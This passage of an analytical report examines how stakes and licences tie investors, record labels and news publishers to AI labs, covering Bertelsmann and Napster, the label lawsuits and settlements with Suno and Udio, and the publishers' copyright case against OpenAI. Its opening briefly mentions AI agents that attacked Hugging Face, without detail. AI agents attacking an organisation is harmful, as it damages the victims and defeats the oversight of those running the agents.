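But Nadella's rules were for companies that use AI, and Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it. He also wrote that a model provider's assurances don't relieve its customers of responsibility. That is good advice for customers, but it could help a provider, or a company that resells its models, share the blame with those customers after an accident. Neither Nadella nor Suleyman is known to have publicly asked OpenAI for a particular change, such as monitoring all its internal tests.

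### How much private pressure could be missing

A shareholder trying to correct a lab might do so privately, because a public warning could lower the value of its own shares and help plaintiffs. If Microsoft said nothing in public, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was pressing OpenAI every week or not at all.

The documents from Musk's lawsuit partly solve this problem, because they include messages that the executives never expected to publish. They show Microsoft asking about revenue, subscriptions, competitors and directors. But Musk's lawyers chose them to support his case, and had little reason to include an email in which Microsoft asked for more safety testing. Microsoft could have introduced such emails itself, but the jury was deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, so they might not have helped its defence much. The judge also limited questions about the 2025 recapitalisation,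 and the trial ended before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The evidence that Microsoft pressed mainly for commercial advantage is fairly strong for the years up to 2023. It had a formal role in safety reviews, and the best-documented dispute about that role is whether Microsoft itself skipped one. We have too little evidence to tell what it has privately asked of OpenAI in 2026. The Deployment Safety Board's records would show whether Microsoft ever asked for a delay, and a plaintiff such as the Adams estate could seek them in discovery.

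## Record companies and the services they sued, from Napster to Suno and Udio

The music industry has already been through one such dispute from start to finish. In 2000 the German media group Bertelsmann financed Napster, a file-sharing service that Bertelsmann's own record company was suing. The other record companies kept suing Napster, and later sued Bertelsmann too. In 2024 the record companies sued two AI music generators, Suno and Udio. They reportedly asked for shares in both as part of a settlement. The record companies faced much the same choices as Disney, although Suno and Udio make only music and so are not AI labs.

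### Bertelsmann changes sides

Napster let people copy songs from each other's computers without paying. The big record companies, including Bertelsmann's label, BMG, sued it in December 1999. In July 2000 a federal judge in San Francisco, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered Napster to stop its users from trading the plaintiffs' music. An appeals court suspended the order two days later while it considered the case.

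Bertelsmann announced its alliance with Napster on October 31, while the appeal was pending. It agreed to lend Napster the money to build a subscription service that would pay copyright owners, and received a warrant to buy part of the company. The loans eventually came to about $85 million. BMG promised to drop its claim and license its music, but only once the new service was running.

That never happened, so BMG did not have to withdraw and was still a plaintiff when the appeals court ruled mostly for the labels in February 2001.

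Universal, Sony, Warner and EMI had little reason to follow Bertelsmann. Each owned its recordings, which BMG could not license. They were already winning in court and planning their own subscription services, so they had nothing to gain from letting a rival control the most popular music service on the internet. In February 2001, Napster offered the industry $1 billion over five years, and the four companies turned it down. Music publishers, who control the songs rather than the recordings, had a separate lawsuit.

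Napster closed its file-sharing service in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Bertelsmann tried to buy its remaining assets, but a bankruptcy judge blocked the sale.

### The other labels sue Bertelsmann

Songwriters and publishers sued Bertelsmann in February 2003, and Universal and EMI followed in May. They argued that Napster would have closed months earlier without Bertelsmann's money, and that Bertelsmann was therefore partly responsible for the copying in those months. Bertelsmann said it had only lent Napster money. In 2004 Patel let the claims go ahead, because the plaintiffs alleged that Bertelsmann also had control over how Napster operated.

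No court decided whether Bertelsmann was liable. Bertelsmann paid Universal $60 million in 2006. In 2007 it paid Warner $110 million, agreed to pay music publishers up to $130 million, and settled with EMI for an undisclosed sum. The known amounts add up to as much as $300 million, about three and a half times what Bertelsmann had lent.

Bertelsmann's decision to fund Napster did not save it, because the other labels held separate claims and no one could settle for all of them. The money may have kept Napster open a little longer, but it also gave the other labels a second, much richer defendant. This is somewhat reassuring about stakes in AI labs, where many companies also hold separate claims. It is less reassuring for a harm like the Hugging Face break-in, where one victim holds most of the evidence and the largest claim.

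### Shares in Spotify

The labels did better with Spotify. When the streaming service needed licences for its 2008 launch, the big labels and an agency for independent labels received shares for a token price as well as licensing their music. Swedish press reports put their combined holding at about 18%. When Spotify listed on the stock market in April 2018, artists wanted to know whether they would get any of the proceeds. Sony sold about half its shares for roughly $750 million and passed on roughly $250 million to artists and the labels it distributed, including artists who hadn't repaid their advances. Warner sold all its shares for $504 million and credited $126 million to artists' accounts, where the money went first towards any unpaid advances. Universal kept its shares, but when Taylor Swift signed with it that November, she made it promise to give artists part of the proceeds of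 any sale, whatever they owed. In 2023 the hip-hop duo Black Sheep sued Universal, alleging that it had accepted lower royalties from Spotify in exchange for shares and kept the benefit.

### The suits against Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate songs, with vocals and instruments, from written requests. Universal, Sony and Warner sued both in June 2024, Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024) describes the lawsuits as the first of their kind over AI-generated sound. SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025) reports that the labels alleged copying on an "almost unimaginable scale" to "saturate the market", and sought an injunction and damages.

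A year later the two sides were negotiating. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels in Talks to Settle Fights With AI Firms Udio, Suno* (2025) reported that all three majors wanted licence fees and "a small amount of equity" in each company, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. At a panel the year before, the Australian lawyer Kate Haddock had predicted that many AI copyright cases would end in private settlements that might include shares, according to Stuff.

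Three of the six disputes have since ended in a settlement.

| Label and defendant | Position in late 2026 | Shares | Effect on the label's claims | Limits on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Settled October 29, 2025 | None announced | Ended the lawsuit | Users can't download songs; new service uses licensed music |
| Warner and Udio | Settled November 19, 2025 | None announced | Warner dropped its claims | New models train on licensed music |
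| Warner and Suno | Settled November 25, 2025 | None announced | Ended the lawsuit | Suno retires its old models and restricts downloads |
| Universal and Suno | Second lawsuit in September 2026 | None known | Claims continue | None agreed |
| Sony and Suno | Second lawsuit in September 2026 | None known | Claims continue | None agreed |
| Sony and Udio | No known settlement | None known | Claims continue | None agreed |

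None of the companies has published a full agreement. Universal Music Group (2025) called its deal with Udio a "compensatory legal settlement", which suggests a payment for past copying in addition to the new licences, but Newsday noted that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno* (2025) reported the same about Warner's deal. Such settlements almost always release the defendant from claims over past copying. The companies haven't made public how far each release goes or whether it covers models that Udio or Suno build on the old ones.

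It is also unclear whether the labels got the shares they reportedly wanted. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, says labels settled for licensing deals and "equity stakes" but not which label got what. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026. The investors listed in Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) are all investment firms, but a label could still hold shares from the earlier settlement. If Warner had received 1% of Suno in November 2025, when investors valued the company at $2.45 billion, its shares would have risen from about $25 million to $54 million by June.

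### What the product limits did

Outsiders can check only the part of the settlements that limits the products. Newsday reported that Udio stopped letting people download their songs as soon as it settled with Universal, which angered paying users and apparently drove many away. The concession was valuable to the labels because songs that users can't take off Udio can't compete with the labels' own on Spotify. It also protects other musicians, including those who have no contract with Universal.

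Warner's deal with Suno set looser limits. According to RAMP's *Warner Music Group & Suno Ink Partnership*, free users would no longer be able to download songs, while subscribers would get a monthly download allowance and could pay for more. As part of the deal, Warner licensed music to Suno and sold it Songkick, a concert listings service.

Suno had agreed to retire the models it had trained without licences, and in September 2026 it launched replacements called v6, developed with Warner, BMG and Believe, a French music distributor. This BMG is a newer company than the one that sued Napster, but Bertelsmann owns it too. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) observed that Suno was replacing the models Warner had sued over with models Warner helped to make. A court might have ordered something similar, but probably not before 2027.

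Believe got its deal without a lawsuit. In April it refused to distribute songs made with Suno to streaming services, but it reversed that policy when it became a partner, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). A distributor can put pressure on an AI company by refusing its products, as Amazon did with shopping agents. But now that Believe carries some of these songs, they can reach the same services as human musicians' work, and Udio's limits don't prevent that.

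### Universal and Sony carry on against Suno

Nine days after the v6 launch, Universal and Sony filed a second lawsuit against Suno in Massachusetts. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the judge had told them to bring a parallel case instead of adding more recordings to the first one. The original lawsuit concerns 560 recordings and the new one 60,202. At the limit of $150,000 per work for wilful copying, the maximum damages would be $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second, which is well above Suno's valuation. The minimum in the second case would be about $45 million. Its maximum and minimum could both fall if the court counted a whole album as one work.

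The labels also object to v6 itself, arguing that Suno found an indirect way to train it on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company had built v6 from the ground up, using licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users. He said v6 also drew on "technical and preference learnings" from the earlier models. If those models were trained on Universal's recordings, Suno may still benefit from the original copying, even after replacing them under its settlement with Warner. The court hasn't ruled on this.

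In its October answer in the continuing case, Suno admitted that it had built its models from millions of recordings and had downloaded training audio from YouTube with a free program called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno says this was fair use. It also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, a defence that applies when an owner uses copyright to gain more power than the law intended, for example over competitors.

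On October 30, Suno asked the judge to pause the second lawsuit until he decides the fair use question in the first. Motions that could resolve the first case without a trial are due by June 22, 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) lists two other questions that the first case may answer. One is whether large numbers of AI songs count as harm to the market for the originals, even if no AI song copies a particular recording. The other is whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes videos harder to download, is the kind of digital lock that US law protects. A ruling that it is would help the YouTube creators who are suing AI companies, and might help Google, which has let others argue the point.

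Sony has settled with neither company. The labels had sued Udio in New York, and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported that Sony filed a second lawsuit there over thousands more recordings after a judge refused to let it expand its original case.

Warner's settlement with Suno did not stop Universal or Sony from pursuing their lawsuits, just as Bertelsmann's loan to Napster had not stopped the other record companies in 2000. The settlement made their case harder in one way, because Suno can now point to licensed models and a major label as a partner. But it also helps them show that a market for licences exists, as Disney's agreement with OpenAI could do in the case against Midjourney.

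### Musicians who sued for themselves

The labels don't own all the music that Suno and Udio may have copied. Many independent musicians own their recordings, and Reuters reported in June that more than 1,800 of them support class actions against the two companies. Those lawsuits can continue regardless of what the major labels agree to.

Every recorded song has two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the words and melody, so a record company's settlement doesn't cover songs that belong to other publishers. Round Hill, a music publisher, sued Suno in August 2026.

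In Europe, collecting societies, which license songs for large numbers of writers and publishers, have led the challenge. GEMA, the German society, won its case against Suno in Munich in the summer of 2026, a win that *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) called a landmark. Suno disagrees with the ruling and may appeal, according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). A society like GEMA is well suited to this kind of case because it can spread the cost of a lawsuit over its members, and no single member has to risk its own relationship with the AI company.

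Other claims don't depend on who owns a song. The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts that accuses Suno of extracting and exploiting the features that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. A label might license every recording an artist has made and still have no right to license the artist's identity. Suno told Axios that the claims were without merit.

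Session musicians are in a weaker position because they usually own neither the recording nor the song. They couldn't easily sue Suno or Udio, so their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over the settlements. AFM (2026) alleges that the labels didn't pay the musicians or tell the union which recordings they had licensed. The union's contract with the labels requires notice and payment when a label puts an old recording to a "new use", and the union says AI training counts as a new use.

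The labels asked the court to dismiss the case. Houghton explains that they argue the contract sets no rate for AI and that the union should raise the matter in its next round of bargaining. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reports that Universal called the clause "a rate-conversion provision" in a letter to the court. That reading of the contract may be sound, but it is somewhat at odds with the labels' claim to courts in 2024 that Suno and Udio were harming human musicians. The union has emphasized the contrast.

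If the judge lets the musicians' case against their labels continue, the union could use discovery to ask for the AI licences and a list of the recordings they cover. The public might then learn whether the labels received shares, which the labels' lawsuits against the AI companies did not reveal.

### How a label's interests can part from its artists'

A label and its artists both want AI companies to pay for music, but they may prefer different kinds of payment. Suppose a contract gives artists a quarter of licence income but says nothing about shares, and an AI company offers the label either $100 million in fees or shares worth $80 million. The label would keep $75 million of the fees and pay artists $25 million, but it could keep all $80 million in shares. By taking the smaller offer, the label gains $5 million and its artists lose $25 million. A label can still choose to share the proceeds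 with its artists, as Sony did with its Spotify money, but artists who have to rely on that are in a poor bargaining position.

Owning shares can also change what a label wants from the product. A label that owns part of Suno, or earns a share of its revenue, has a reason to want it to grow, while a songwriter who thinks Suno is replacing her would be glad to see it close.

In June 2025, two days after the report that labels wanted equity, Complete Music Update (2025) wrote that musicians feared being shut out of the deals. It quoted Phil Kear of the UK's Musicians' Union, who asked whether the labels would seek musicians' consent and what share of the money they would get. The Music Artists Coalition, an American artists' group, also asked about consent and artists' share of the money a day after Universal settled with Udio (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from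 Irving Azoff*).

Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff that the company would ask for explicit consent before an AI imitated an artist's voice or reworked an existing song, Complete Music Update reported that November. His promise covered what users could make, but it was less clear whether artists could refuse to let Udio train on their music.

Accounts also differ on when artists will be paid. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in September 2026 that its artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's two million subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). The Next Web, covering the same launch, said labels were getting paid immediately while artists would have to wait for a product that did not yet exist. Both could be right if Warner pays artists from its licence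 income and a later product adds more. Warner hasn't published the split, so artists can't check whether this is the case.

There is a good case that musicians gained anyway. *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, an opinion piece in Music Business Worldwide, argued that the settlement proved AI companies would pay for training after years of saying they couldn't. A musician with no contract at Universal can use that argument in the next negotiation. But the argument is mainly about whether AI companies will pay, and less about who gets the money.

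### Shares as a result of suing

Unlike Microsoft or Amazon, the labels had no known stake in Suno or Udio when they sued, and any shares they received resulted from the lawsuits. By the test for restraint, Warner looks like a company that sold its claim, because it pursued its lawsuit for 17 months and stopped when Suno agreed to pay and to replace its models.

Warner also continued to bring lawsuits. Its publishing arm and Sony Music sued Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, alleging that the company had scraped lyrics and sheet music from websites and destroyed printed copies to scan them, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Kyncl told staff that licensing was the most effective way to protect artists but that litigation still mattered. Litigation supports licensing, because an AI company has less reason to buy a licence from a label that never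 sues.

The settlement could still make Warner reluctant to sue Suno later. Warner told investors in August that its AI licences would "contribute materially" to growth in streaming revenue from October 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*. If Suno broke its promises, Warner would have to weigh a lawsuit against income its shareholders expect. That income ties Warner to Suno even if Warner owns no shares in it.

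Warner could also lose out if either side wins the remaining lawsuits outright. If Suno wins on fair use, other AI companies may decide they don't need a licence from Warner, and Suno may pay less when its current licence runs out. If Universal and Sony win billions of dollars, Suno may go bankrupt and stop paying Warner. Warner would probably do best if the two labels won on the law and then settled for a sum Suno could afford.

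## News companies, their owners' AI investments and the OpenAI copyright case

News companies put pressure on AI labs by suing them for copying articles and by reporting what they do wrong. A financial tie to a lab could lead a publisher to drop a claim or make an editor less willing to run a damaging story. The lawsuits are easier to study because court records are public, and so far there is little evidence in them that AI money has deterred publishers from pursuing claims. There is much less evidence on whether it has affected coverage.

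### Licences, company stakes and owners' stakes

Licences are by far the most common tie between news companies and AI labs. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, licensed its articles to OpenAI in May 2024, in a deal the Journal said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A publisher with a licence can still sue other labs, but it will want a good price from the lab it has a deal with when the contract comes up for renewal.

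News companies rarely own shares in AI labs. The publisher of the Daily Mail invested in ProRata, a start-up that wants to pay publishers when chatbots use their work, but ProRata is not a lab. No large American news publisher is known to own part of an AI lab.

Some owners of news companies also hold a stake in an AI lab, either personally or through another business. That stake does not appear in the news company's accounts. If the lab's value falls, the owner loses money but the news company does not, and the owner usually chooses who runs the news company.

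| Owner | News companies | Interest in AI developers | What the news companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | The Washington Post | Amazon shares, a personal investment in Perplexity, and his own AI start-up | Licensed the Post to OpenAI in April 2025 and joined a Perplexity programme that October |
| Marc Benioff | Time | Runs Salesforce, which first invested in Anthropic in 2023 | Made deals with OpenAI and Perplexity in 2024 |
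| Xavier Niel | Nice-Matin, and formerly a large share of Le Monde | Invested in Mistral, the leading French AI developer, in 2023 | Le Monde made deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta |
| Rodolphe Saadé | BFM TV, La Provence, La Tribune | Invested in Mistral in 2023; his shipping company signed a €100 million contract with it in 2025 | The contract covers fact-checking tools for his news outlets |

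None of these news companies is known to have sued an AI developer over its articles. That fits the ownership explanation, but most news companies without such an owner haven't sued either.

Jeff Bezos owns the Post and about 8% of Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so he indirectly holds a little over 1% of Anthropic. Suppose the Post could win $100 million by suing Anthropic. Ignoring legal fees, Bezos would lose money overall if the ruling reduced Anthropic's value by more than about $8.5 billion. The Post would still gain the full $100 million, so its managers and Bezos could reasonably disagree about whether to sue.

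Publishers' responses to Perplexity offer a better comparison. News Corp's Dow Jones and New York Post sued the company in October 2024, and The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued in December 2025. The Washington Post, whose owner Jeff Bezos has invested in Perplexity, instead joined a programme in which Perplexity shares subscription revenue with publishers. CNN, Condé Nast and the Los Angeles Times also joined, and Bezos owns none of them, so the Post may have had reasons other than his investment.

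Ownership doesn't explain the Post's licence with OpenAI well either, because the newspaper signed it ten months before Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI.

In January 2024, when Salesforce already owned part of Anthropic, Benioff said that AI companies had stolen their training data and should pay for it. Time made its deal with OpenAI that June, which suggests that he mainly wanted payment.

### French publishers sued Meta but not Mistral

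In March 2025, three French associations of publishers and authors sued Meta in Paris for training AI on their members' books. They are not known to have sued Mistral.

Niel's and Saadé's investments in Mistral probably don't explain why the French associations sued Meta and not Mistral. The associations represent the book trade, and neither man controls them. They also had better evidence against Meta. An American lawsuit had already revealed internal messages about Meta's use of pirated book collections, and the associations said they had found their members' books in Meta's data. Mistral has disclosed little about its training data, and no comparable lawsuit has forced it to disclose more. A lawsuit in one country can therefore give victims in another evidence that a company would otherwise keep private.

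News companies have different reasons not to take action against Mistral. Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, licensed its stories to Mistral in January 2025. Le Monde's known AI deals are with Mistral's foreign competitors, so Niel's investment in Mistral doesn't seem to have steered the paper towards it. Niel has also transferred his Le Monde shares to a fund meant to protect the paper's independence, so he has less influence there than Bezos has at the Post.

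### Publishers that license one AI company and sue another

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University keeps a public tracker of publishers' deals and disputes with AI companies. Publishers don't announce every deal, so any total based on public announcements is too low. A count limited to the plaintiffs in one lawsuit is smaller but clearer. In February 2025, 14 publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Six of them had a licence with OpenAI or announced one the next day.

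| Publisher | Has a licence with | Has sued |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Perplexity |
| Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider) | OpenAI | Cohere |
| The Atlantic | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon | Cohere |
| The Guardian | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Vox Media | OpenAI | Cohere |

The Times is the newest plaintiff against Brave, which makes a web browser and search engine. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Times and other publishers sued on November 2, 2026, alleging that Brave had scraped their work and passed it to AI firms.

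None of these publishers has sued a company that was paying it for the same kind of use. EFF, a digital rights group that thinks AI developers have the better legal argument, wrote that developers were making as many licensing deals as they could "to stave off future litigation". The table is consistent with that, but licences also strengthen lawsuits against companies that haven't bought one, as in the film and music cases. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, cites the Times's licence with Amazon and Axel Springer's with OpenAI as proof that a market for training data exists.

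The Times also has an indirect tie to OpenAI. Amazon, which reportedly pays the newspaper $20 million to $25 million a year to license its content, has owned part of OpenAI since early 2026. The Times didn't drop its lawsuit against OpenAI when Amazon became a shareholder. There will be better evidence on whether these deals prevent lawsuits when the big licences expire. If News Corp's contract with OpenAI ends in 2029 without a renewal, and News Corp then sues over new copying, the licence had probably kept it from suing before.

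### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023. That December, The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest outside shareholder, Microsoft. In April 2025, a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The other news plaintiffs are the Daily News and several newspapers with the same owner, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and Ziff Davis, a digital publisher. None of them is known to own part of an AI lab.

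The news publishers say OpenAI copied 10.8 million of their works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, a little under 1% of OpenAI's 2026 valuation. The real sum could be far lower, for example if a court counted each newspaper edition as one work.

In September 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted books and articles is fair use. The law professor Matthew Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's answer will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs want Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft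 infringed their copyrights by pirating books and copying them for training.

OpenAI's central argument is that news articles consist largely of facts, which nobody owns. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that training extracts patterns of language and information about the world, a very different purpose from informing a newspaper's readers. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT almost never repeats an article word for word. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying from the plaintiffs' works.

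That rate is tiny, but OpenAI also says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a day, that rate would mean about 1,200 copied passages a day. Most would be short, since the longest any expert found in real conversations was 43 words.

The publishers' experts tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce articles. They sent more than 250 million prompts, some to versions the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT is a poor way to read old Times articles for free, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have paid to copy them.

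OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who used data on individuals to test whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites. He found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but offered no measurement of their own. The Times has also gained subscribers since ChatGPT appeared, passing 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI cites the publishers' own use of AI against them, as Midjourney did with the film studios. Times employees use OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer, and OpenAI presents this as evidence of how useful the technology is.

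The publishers have already lost one claim. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI bypassed a digital lock by ignoring robots.txt, the kind of file Amazon uses to tell labs' crawlers to stay out. Stein dismissed the claim because robots.txt entries "are merely requests" (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

In October, Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had requested this, saying that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict of interest. The author denies the allegation, and the plaintiffs didn't oppose the request (Albanese, 2026, in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

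The US Department of Justice supported OpenAI's position on training in a September 4 filing. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the department wants courts to treat copying inside a lab separately from what a model later outputs to the public. That would leave publishers some ability to sue over outputs but remove most of their claim over training.

### The fight over evidence

In December 2025, OpenAI objected to three orders requiring it to give the plaintiffs ChatGPT users' conversations (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Stein upheld the orders the following month. OpenAI's expert later used 20 million of those conversations in the company's defence, to argue that verbatim copying is rare.

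The publishers say OpenAI withheld much more. In July 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They say an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony shows that the company could have produced the data they had long wanted. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for the newspapers' articles. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the accusation, but it has denied wrongdoing in the wider case.

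If the accusation is right, even a rich plaintiff with good lawyers may need years to get basic facts out of a lab.

The Inquirer reprinted its article from the Times, so the main public account of the dispute came from one of the parties. The article discloses that the Times is a plaintiff, but it quotes two lawyers for the publishers and none for OpenAI.

### Who took sides in the 56 briefs

Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither. Kang, whose organisation filed for the defendants, thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

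| Filer | Business interest | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures | Early investor in OpenAI | Defendants |
| Midjourney and Runway | AI developers facing copyright lawsuits of their own | Defendants |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Members have included Amazon and Google | Defendants |
| Chamber of Progress | Has represented Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Defendants |
| Recording Industry Association of America | Represents labels that have licensed music to AI companies | Plaintiffs |
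| News/Media Alliance | Represents more than 2,200 news and magazine publishers | Plaintiffs |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Runs Wikipedia and sells AI companies faster access to its data | Neither |

Khosla Ventures, which invested in OpenAI in 2019, is the clearest example of a shareholder using a brief to protect its stake. Rijo reports that it filed as an investor. Midjourney and Runway told Stein that AI encourages human creativity, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A ruling for OpenAI would help both companies in their own cases. A group of AI start-ups filed for the other side, possibly because a start-up that pays for its data would like its competitors to pay too.

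Hendrix's lists of the organisations on each side do not name the labs' biggest owners, such as Amazon, Google, Nvidia and SoftBank, or the publishers that have licensed their articles to OpenAI. Some of these companies took part indirectly, through trade bodies. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, reported that the Chamber of Progress represents Amazon and Google, among others. Amazon pays the Times for its articles, but the Chamber of Progress, which has represented Amazon, argues that OpenAI does not have to pay for them.

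A publisher that doesn't want to annoy an AI company it licenses to can also let its trade association speak for it. Warner earns money from its licence to Suno, but the association that represents the big American labels still backed the plaintiffs against OpenAI. It had already filed against Anthropic in March 2026, in a lawsuit brought by music publishers, as Music Business Worldwide reported. The News/Media Alliance also filed against Anthropic.

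Some filers did not clearly support either side. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, which represents many Hollywood stars, said they were not seeking a particular outcome. Fischer nevertheless counts their brief as support for the Times. Hendrix notes that they argued licences for AI training are workable, which helps the plaintiffs. The Wikimedia Foundation agreed with OpenAI that training was probably fair use, but said that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

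### Where were the film studios?

Hendrix's lists don't include any film studios or the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body. Fischer's account of Hollywood's support for the Times doesn't either, though it covers actors, unions, talent agencies and music groups. Neither writer tried to name every filer, so a studio could have joined a less prominent brief.

The studios Disney, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros. had earlier filed a joint brief against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had copied material from Thomson Reuters to build a legal research tool. They told the appeals court that copyright law has no exception for new technology. LawNext (2025) summarised their brief in December 2025, the same month Disney agreed to invest in OpenAI. Disney was therefore opposing a broad right to train AI on copyrighted work while arranging to buy a stake in an AI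 lab.

The Motion Picture Association demanded "immediate action" from OpenAI over Sora 2, according to ARS Law's *The MPA vs. OpenAI*. It also sent ByteDance its own legal warning in February 2026, according to a Los Angeles Times story quoted by Currier (2026).

Amazon owns part of OpenAI, and its film studio joined the association in 2024. This may give the association a reason to hold back in the OpenAI case, because trade bodies usually avoid positions that an important member strongly opposes.

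But a studio's absence from the list of briefs is weak evidence of restraint. Universal has no known stake in OpenAI, and it isn't on the list either. The studios may see little need to file a 57th brief in a case about books and news articles when they have their own lawsuit against Midjourney. They may also be waiting for an appeal, the stage at which they filed the Ross brief. The Copyright Alliance, which filed for the plaintiffs, may already have represented their views, since Disney and the Motion Picture Association have both been members.

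### Do owners' interests change the news?

It is harder to tell whether a stake or licence affects reporting, because editors leave no public record when they decide against a story. Research on other industries gives mixed results.

*Corporate Ownership and News Bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) examined how American newspapers covered a 1996 law that let companies own more television stations. Some of the newspapers had parent companies that owned stations and stood to gain. Coverage differed substantially according to the parent's financial interest. As with AI regulation, the owners wanted something from the government, and readers could not easily check what a newspaper had left out.

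In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2017) found that film reviewers at outlets owned by News Corp and Time Warner didn't favour films from their owners' studios. They matched the studios' films with similar ones from competitors, to separate favouritism from ordinary differences in taste. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, for every 13 films. The outlets also didn't seem to choose which films to review in a way that helped their owners.

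Both findings may be right. Readers can easily compare one film review with twenty others, so a biased critic risks embarrassment. They have no such comparison for an investigation into a lab's safety practices, and the owner's stake in the lab may be worth billions of dollars.

Licences are closer to advertising than to ownership, because the publisher depends on a company's regular payments. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, found that American newspapers wrote less about a car manufacturer's safety recalls if it had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was larger for more serious recalls. For AI, this is the most worrying result of the three, because it concerns a product's safety and an ordinary commercial relationship.

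None of these studies involved an AI licence or a stake in a lab, and no known published study has properly tested the effect of either. Researchers could test licences with existing data by counting each outlet's critical stories about OpenAI before and after it signed, and comparing the change with that at outlets that signed nothing over the same period. They would need to separate news articles from opinion pieces and account for the possibility that publishers on good terms with OpenAI are more likely to sign. They should also look for the opposite bias, because a newspaper suing a lab has a reason to publish critical stories about it.

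The public evidence so far is mostly about whether news outlets disclose their owners' interests. In October 2025, NPR reported that the Washington Post had published three editorials in about two weeks on matters in which Bezos or Amazon had an undisclosed interest. One supported self-driving cars in Washington, where an Amazon company wanted to operate them. Time has disclosed in articles about Anthropic that Benioff's company is an investor. The Post's omissions were in its opinion pages, which Bezos openly directs, and don't show that he has interfered with its news reporting.

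The effect of a licence on coverage probably also depends on its share of the publisher's revenue. Amazon's reported payments to the Times are less than 1% of the newspaper's annual revenue, so an editor has little reason to worry about losing them. A small publisher that gets a tenth of its income from one lab has much more reason to worry, and would be more likely to soften its coverage.

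## Who sues when the injured company does not

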